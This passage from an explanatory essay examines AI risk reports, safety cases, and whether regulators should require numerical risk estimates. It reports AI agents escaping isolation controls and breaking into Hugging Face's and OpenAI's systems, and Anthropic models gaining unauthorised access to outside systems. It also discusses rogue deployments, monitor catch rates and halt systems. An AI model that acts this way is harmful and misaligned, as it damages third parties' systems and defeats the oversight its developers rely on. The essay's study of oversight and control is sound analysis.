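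| Limited capability | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

The risk in both rows can be called "low" today, but after one large advance in AI, the risk in the second row is fifty times higher. If a company published only the word "low", its readers could not see this. Anthropic's long argument let METR find the disagreement, and numbers for each step would also have shown how large it was.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether the conclusions followed from the claims, whether the evidence cited was strong enough, and whether the public version gave a fair impression. They found a problem with the public version, which left out examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker. They could not examine the records of what the AI models had done or try to get past the monitors.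 Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

This tests whether a narrative persuades informed readers, not whether it is accurate. No catastrophe has happened that could show who was right, and the two sides may have meant different probabilities by "low".

METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered AI that automates research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's AI had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be read in several ways. Outsiders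 therefore have to trust METR's judgement about material they cannot see, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

Engineers in other dangerous industries often use a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, such as "an AI in training cannot damage outside systems", and divides it into smaller claims until each one has evidence behind it. The evidence can be a probability, a test result or an expert's opinion, so a safety case can contain either a structured risk model or a narrative.

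The author also has to show how the smaller claims combine. If the main claim depends on five independent claims all being true, and each is 95 per cent certain, it is only 77 per cent certain. If any one of three independent barriers is enough to prevent harm, and each fails 10 per cent of the time, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. Prose that lists five or three reassuring facts can sound equally convincing in both cases.

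In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success. The company made the proposal during a pause of almost two weeks, which began after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complexity.

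By November OpenAI had begun to adopt them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI keeps using its strongest models to test the barriers. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

An inspector could test the last of these claims with a stopwatch. Showing that 35 seconds is fast enough is harder, because that depends on how much damage an AI could do before it is halted and how long people take to notice a problem and order the halt. If they take six hours, cutting the 35 seconds to five would make almost no difference, and a safety case that covers only the halt system would leave out most of the delay.

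Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, doubts that outsiders should focus on checking such arguments yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have investigators form hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the investigators are competent.

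### Did anyone foresee the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and they got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

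METR had come close to describing this in May, two months before the break-in. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission, among the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the findings, reports that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust.

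METR's warning identified the right kind of danger but not the specific accident, as the Reactor Safety Study had done before Three Mile Island. METR was studying agents working inside the developers, whereas these agents were taking a test and attacked another company. The forecast also can't be scored, because "plausibly" would have fitted just as well if nothing had happened. If METR had given a 20 per cent chance of such an incident within six months, its Brier score on this question would have been 0.64, and a 70 per cent chance would have scored 0.09.

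OpenAI's policies partly covered the danger. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from May, applies to some internal uses of AI where the risk comes from getting around oversight. The older *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical one during development, so neither rule would cover a High model that did harm during a test.

The quantitative models did no better, because all nine of SaferAI's cyberattack scenarios start with human criminals or spies who use AI as a tool. More accurate probabilities for those scenarios would not have helped anyone anticipate this incident. Wisakanto and colleagues' method might have, since assessors list everything an AI system has access to and could affect, but nobody has published such an assessment of OpenAI's tests.

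The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in the month of the break-in, ranked OpenAI first among developers for risk assessment because the company ran a wide range of tests and worked with varied outside testers. That grade measures how much assessment a company does, and the break-in shows that a company can do more than its rivals and still miss something.

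Anthropic's experience is more directly relevant to arguments that rely on a lack of evidence. After searching about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests, the company announced in July that its AI had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems in three incidents. The search had missed a set of records, and in August staff found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million records, which found no other incidents of similar severity.

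The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable AI model covered in Anthropic's February report on automated research. The company had no evidence of the incident for seven months because nobody had looked in the right place. All four incidents happened because an outside partner had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic had told the AI that it was in a simulation, so the incidents are weaker evidence about its aims, but they are strong evidence that a company can miss a failure.

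### Should regulators require numbers?

The main argument for numerical risk estimates comes from SaferAI's researchers, who say developers need them to judge whether their safeguards are sufficient. Numbers would also let a regulator compare companies. At present, a regulator cannot tell whether the risk Anthropic calls "low" is larger or smaller than the one OpenAI says it has "sufficiently" minimised. A regulator could also enforce a numerical limit, such as an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, whereas a company can defend a rating of "low" against almost any evidence.

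A numerical limit is enforceable only if someone can measure the quantity. Anthropic's policy on automated research refers to progress at twice its pace before AI assistance. METR had rare access to the company's data, but its range for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, is too wide to show whether the pace has doubled.

The probability of a catastrophe is far harder to measure, which is the strongest argument against requiring developers to estimate it. Cotra thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to put confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead, and OpenAI has similar doubts about matching the rigour of nuclear safety cases. Jackson and colleagues warn of false accuracy in detailed models, and the Lewis panel wanted reactor analysts to be free not to give numbers where data were poor.

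A legal limit would also give companies a reason to invent figures. If a developer's honest range were 0.01 to 2 per cent and the limit were 0.1 per cent, it could report 0.05 per cent without contradicting its evidence. NASA's managers presented a design target as an estimate even without such a limit to meet. Once a company has an acceptable figure, it may also stop looking for dangers. Narukawa and colleagues fear the same effect from the very low estimates for Japanese reactors.

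These objections apply much less to the individual steps of an argument than to its total. Developers can measure how often monitors catch planted misbehaviour, how many months a filter had a gap, and how long staff take to notice an escaped agent. URIBurner's summary gives one such figure from METR's work, a catch rate above 80 per cent in artificial scenarios, but that rate may not hold for an AI that is trying to hide. The AI Office could ask for more of these measurements without a new law, because developers who follow the Code already have to send it their test results, their main assumptions and the conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold.
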